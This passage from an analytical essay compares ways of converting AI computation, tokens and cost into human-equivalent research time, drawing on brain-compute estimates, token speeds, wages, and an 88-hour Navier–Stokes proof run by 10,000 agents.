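Dividing a run's FLOP by 10¹⁵ gives a number of seconds of brain time, but Carlsmith did not intend 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a conversion rate. He compared the problem to counting bricks for a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Some number of bricks would be enough, but no number is "equivalent" to the steel. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough to match a brain with ideal software, and the minimum may be far lower. The division shows how long a computer could have matched a brain with such software, but it doesn't measure how much human work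 a 2026 language model did with the same arithmetic.

### Total arithmetic or speed?

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the researcher Ege Erdil argues against inferring the speed of AI thought from a chip's clock speed. Some people make this inference by comparing synapses, which typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, with a graphics chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second. The comparison seems to imply that AI thinks millions of times as fast as people.

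A clock tick is far too short for a language model to complete any useful step. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that used the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 multiplications in sequence for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second.

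Erdil then compared amounts of arithmetic. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about as much arithmetic as one NVIDIA H100 chip. The leading models of 2024 probably took 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token, so a brain could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that total arithmetic was usually the better measure. By that measure, AI would clearly outpace humanity once its chips together performed many times 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, the figure for eight billion brains.

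One reader replied that a system should be judged by how fast it solves problems, not by how many FLOP it uses, and that whenever AI could do a task, it was far faster than people. Erdil answered that "far faster" covered very different ratios. He estimated that a model writes about 20 times as fast as a fast typist, while computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. There were also exceptions, such as chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997, which could match the best players only if they had far more time.

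Other replies defended serial speed. An engineer who worked on AI chips calculated that hardware with a separate arithmetic unit for every weight could run a model one to two million times as fast as the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, which the engineer accepted would be expensive. Erdil called the argument quite speculative and doubted that signals could cross so much hardware quickly enough. The engineer proposed splitting the hardware into thousands of smaller chips.

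Services have since exceeded the limit of 50 tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode generates up to 750 tokens a second, 15 times as many. Erdil's calculation assumed multiplications large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, but a provider can let some units sit idle to answer faster, or use chips with memory closer to those units.

The comparison with the brain is less certain than the hardware calculation. If the brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, that much computation could run the same models at only 10 to 100 tokens a second, which is no faster than they already run. Comparing times on solved problems avoids this uncertainty, since anyone can time a person and a model on a task that both complete, but it doesn't work for tasks that only one of them can complete. Total arithmetic is probably more useful for estimating how much thinking a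 data center can support, and serial speed for estimating how soon a model will finish one difficult argument.

### Tokens and the speed of human language

A model's output can also be compared with human speech and reading. In ordinary English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, although formulas and computer code take more tokens. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, and read silently at about 240 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. A rate of 5 tokens a second is therefore a reasonable round number for silent reading.

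Silent thought may be much faster than speech. In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Korba (1990) had people solve short verbal problems silently and then put their thoughts into full sentences. Measured by the number of words in those sentences, the silent thinking was equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute. That figure counts the words needed to explain the thoughts, not the words that passed through people's minds. Inner speech is often abbreviated, and a single word can stand for a thought that takes a sentence to explain.

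The table shows how long a person working nonstop would need, at each rate, to produce or read the roughly 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run.

| Activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Time for 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 60 | 1.3 | 3,100 years |
| Speaking | 150 | 3.3 | 1,200 years |
| Silent reading | 240 | 5.3 | 770 years |
| Inner speech, by Korba's estimate | 4,000 | 89 | 46 years |

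The rates differ by a factor of 67, and none of them covers thought without words. For *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008), Heavey and Hurlburt gave students beepers that went off at random and asked what was in their minds at that moment. Students reported inner speech in only about a quarter of the samples. They reported images more often, and in about a fifth of the samples they reported a definite thought with neither words nor images. Mathematicians may rely on words even less. Albert Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, which worked mainly with images.

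Converting all of a model's output at the speed of speech or reading will probably exaggerate the human time. A model usually has to write its intermediate steps to build on them over many passes, so it writes much that a person would never put into words. A mathematician, for example, may think a great deal while looking at a diagram for ten minutes and then write a single line of twenty tokens. But a model can also solve some problems without writing any reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Greenblatt's tests, and the conversion would then give a time close to zero.

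### Computation per second of human work

A more direct method is to find tasks that both people and models can do, and divide the model's FLOP by the human time. In an earlier blog post, the researcher Damon Binder found that models typically used around 3 × 10¹² FLOP for each second of human time, about a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If both figures are right, current models do these tasks with far less arithmetic than it would take to imitate the person doing them.

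In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) made a similar comparison for the open problems that AI had solved that year. He counted the computation spent on each problem but not on training, because companies train their models mainly for coding and other profitable work. The companies disclose little, so he estimated the FLOP from the figures they did release.

| Work | Problems with data | Mean FLOP | Range | Mean cost |
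|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Formalizing in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ to 2.0 × 10²¹ | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | — | $2.7 million |

Binder excluded Navier–Stokes from the mean as an outlier. It took about 24,000 times as much computation as the average of the nine other solutions. All three rows work out at about $4 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the costs are not independent evidence for the FLOP figures.

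For the human side, Binder assumed that each problem would take at least as much effort as one published paper, which he estimated at 0.37 years of full-time research. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is 740 hours, or 2.7 million seconds. The mean solution then used

$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{19}}{2.7 \times 10^{6}} \approx 10^{13} \text{ FLOP per second of human time}$$

This is about three times his general rate, which is close for such rough inputs. But a famous problem may take far more effort than one paper. Binder notes that Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Grigori Perelman about as long on the Poincaré conjecture. Someone with the right idea can find a counterexample quickly, though.

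Converting papers into time is also difficult. *How hard have we looked?* (2026), an analysis by AI models under the supervision of the cryptographer Matthew Green, estimated how much effort researchers had put into breaking different kinds of encryption. The models divided each researcher's years among topics in proportion to that person's publications. The analysis includes a warning that the resulting totals may substantially overstate the time people spent. Ratios between topics are probably more reliable because some of the error cancels, but converting machine computation into human time requires the totals.

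The FLOP figures cover only successful solutions. If failed attempts used as much computation as successful ones and were as common as in OpenAI's October release, each result took almost 11 times the computation of a successful attempt. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted only 63% of the October results as full solutions, and counting only those would raise the multiple to 17. The figure for human research time per paper may already include abandoned projects if it comes from dividing total research time by total papers. Comparing it with successful machine runs alone would then make the machines look too efficient.

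The rate changes by a factor of about 200 under different assumptions that are all defensible.

| Assumptions | FLOP per second of human time |
|---|---|
| Mean solution, 0.37 working years | 1 × 10¹³ |
| The same, with failures at October's rate | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| The same, with formalization but no failures | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mean solution, seven working years, no failures | 5 × 10¹¹ |

Formalization makes a large difference because checking a proof in Lean took on average 8.5 times as much computation as finding it, although the two averages cover different sets of problems. Whether to include formalization depends on what the human time covers, since mathematicians normally check their papers but very few formalize them.

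Binder also measured progress without estimating computation. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mentioned them. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of the top 300 each year. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved almost a third, which would have taken more than 25 years at the old rate. These are calendar years of a whole profession's progress, so they can't be compared with one person's working time. The estimate also depends on how many problems happened to be within reach when the models became good enough.

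### Machine costs and wages

Employers can compare a model's bill with a salary without measuring computation. Milkweed's *Compute as People* starts from METR's data, in which $80 of model use did roughly the same work as 13 hours of expert labor. That is about $6 per human hour, enough to rent an H100 for about half an hour at the price Milkweed used. METR valued an engineer's time at about $144 an hour, 24 times as much.

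Half an hour on an H100 at full speed would be about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second of human work, roughly 170 times Binder's rate. The actual gap is smaller, because chips that generate text rarely reach full speed and the price of model use covers more than the chip's arithmetic. Milkweed's figure is therefore only an upper limit on the FLOP, and is consistent with Binder's much lower rate.

The cost per human hour may also depend on the length of the task. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether models were completing longer tasks only because people were spending more on them. He divided the budget a model needed to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours. For o3, the cost reached $350 an hour, more than the human expert's wage. Ord saw moderate evidence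 that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. When models completed tasks near their 50% time horizon, they typically cost about 3% as much as a human, and this percentage did not rise from older models to newer ones. Among successful runs, longer tasks were not more expensive relative to human labor. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as a human, the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

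To reach a two-hour horizon on METR's curve, a model must also complete some tasks of four hours or more, so the budget has to be large enough for those. Ord divided this budget by two hours. His method required a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, while GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. The reply is more convincing about the cost of a typical success, but its main result leaves out the cost of failures, which a customer also has to pay if they don't know in advance which tasks the model will complete.

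Prices also change too fast for any dollar conversion to last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responded to another of Ord's arguments by saying that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls rapidly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 13 a year over the past five years. At that rate, the machine price of a task could fall from $1,000 to about $6 in two years, while the human work in it stayed the same.

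### Navier–Stokes at each exchange rate

The table applies these conversions to the run in which OpenAI found its proof after 88 hours. Conversions that require a FLOP count use Binder's estimate of 6.5 × 10²³. A year without a break has about 8,800 hours, and a working year has 2,000. The last column gives the human time equivalent to one agent running for one hour under each conversion, assuming 10,000 agents ran throughout.

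| Conversion | Calculation | Years without a break | Working years | One agent-hour counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 88 hours | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.36 seconds |
| Wages | $2.7 million at $144 an hour | 2.1 | 9.4 | 1.3 minutes |
| Brain computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 21 | 90 | 12 minutes |
| Agent-hours | 10,000 × 88 hours | 100 | 440 | 1 hour |
| Language | 130 billion tokens at 5 a second | 820 | 3,600 | 8.2 hours |
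| Binder's general rate | 3 × 10¹² FLOP per human second | 6,900 | 30,000 | 68 hours |

The highest figure is almost 700,000 times the lowest. The number of agents, which wall-clock time does not include, accounts for a factor of 10,000 of that difference. Agent-hours count every agent as one person, although nothing suggests that an agent and a person do the same amount of work in an hour.

The other rows depend on what each agent did in its hour. On these figures, an agent performed about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, so by that measure the hour counts as 12 minutes of human time. It is also 68 times as much as models typically use for a second of human work, which would make the hour almost three days. The agent wrote about 41 tokens a second, eight times as many as a person would read, so by reading speed the hour counts as 8 hours.

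The wage figure measures how much expert labor the same money would have bought. At Willison's token price, the run would have cost $6.5 million, enough to pay for about 23 working years instead of nine. If the run cost 3% as much as human labor, as METR's successful tasks did, then $2.7 million would correspond to about 310 working years. But nobody knows whether a search by 10,000 agents is as good value as a two-hour programming task.

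The uncertainty within a single row can also be very large. Across Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the 21-year figure varies from 2,100 years to two and a half months. The FLOP estimate for the run is uncertain too. It implies about 5 × 10¹² FLOP per output token, which would require a model with about 2.5 trillion active parameters if the agents only wrote. A smaller model could have used as much computation if much of it went to reading input and computing attention. With 100 billion active parameters, and counting only the arithmetic on the weights for writing, both FLOP-based figures would be 25 times lower, at about 10 months and 275 years.

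Binder's rate gives the largest figure, but the run is the worst case for using it. The rate comes from tasks that models complete with little waste, while OpenAI's agents tried many approaches that failed, and some probably repeated each other's work. Applying the rate to the total computation counts all of it as useful human labor. If ten mathematicians could have solved the problem in ten years from the same starting point, that would be 100 working years, and the agents would have used 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second of human time, 300 times Binder's rate. The 6,900 years would then mostly measure how inefficiently the agents searched.
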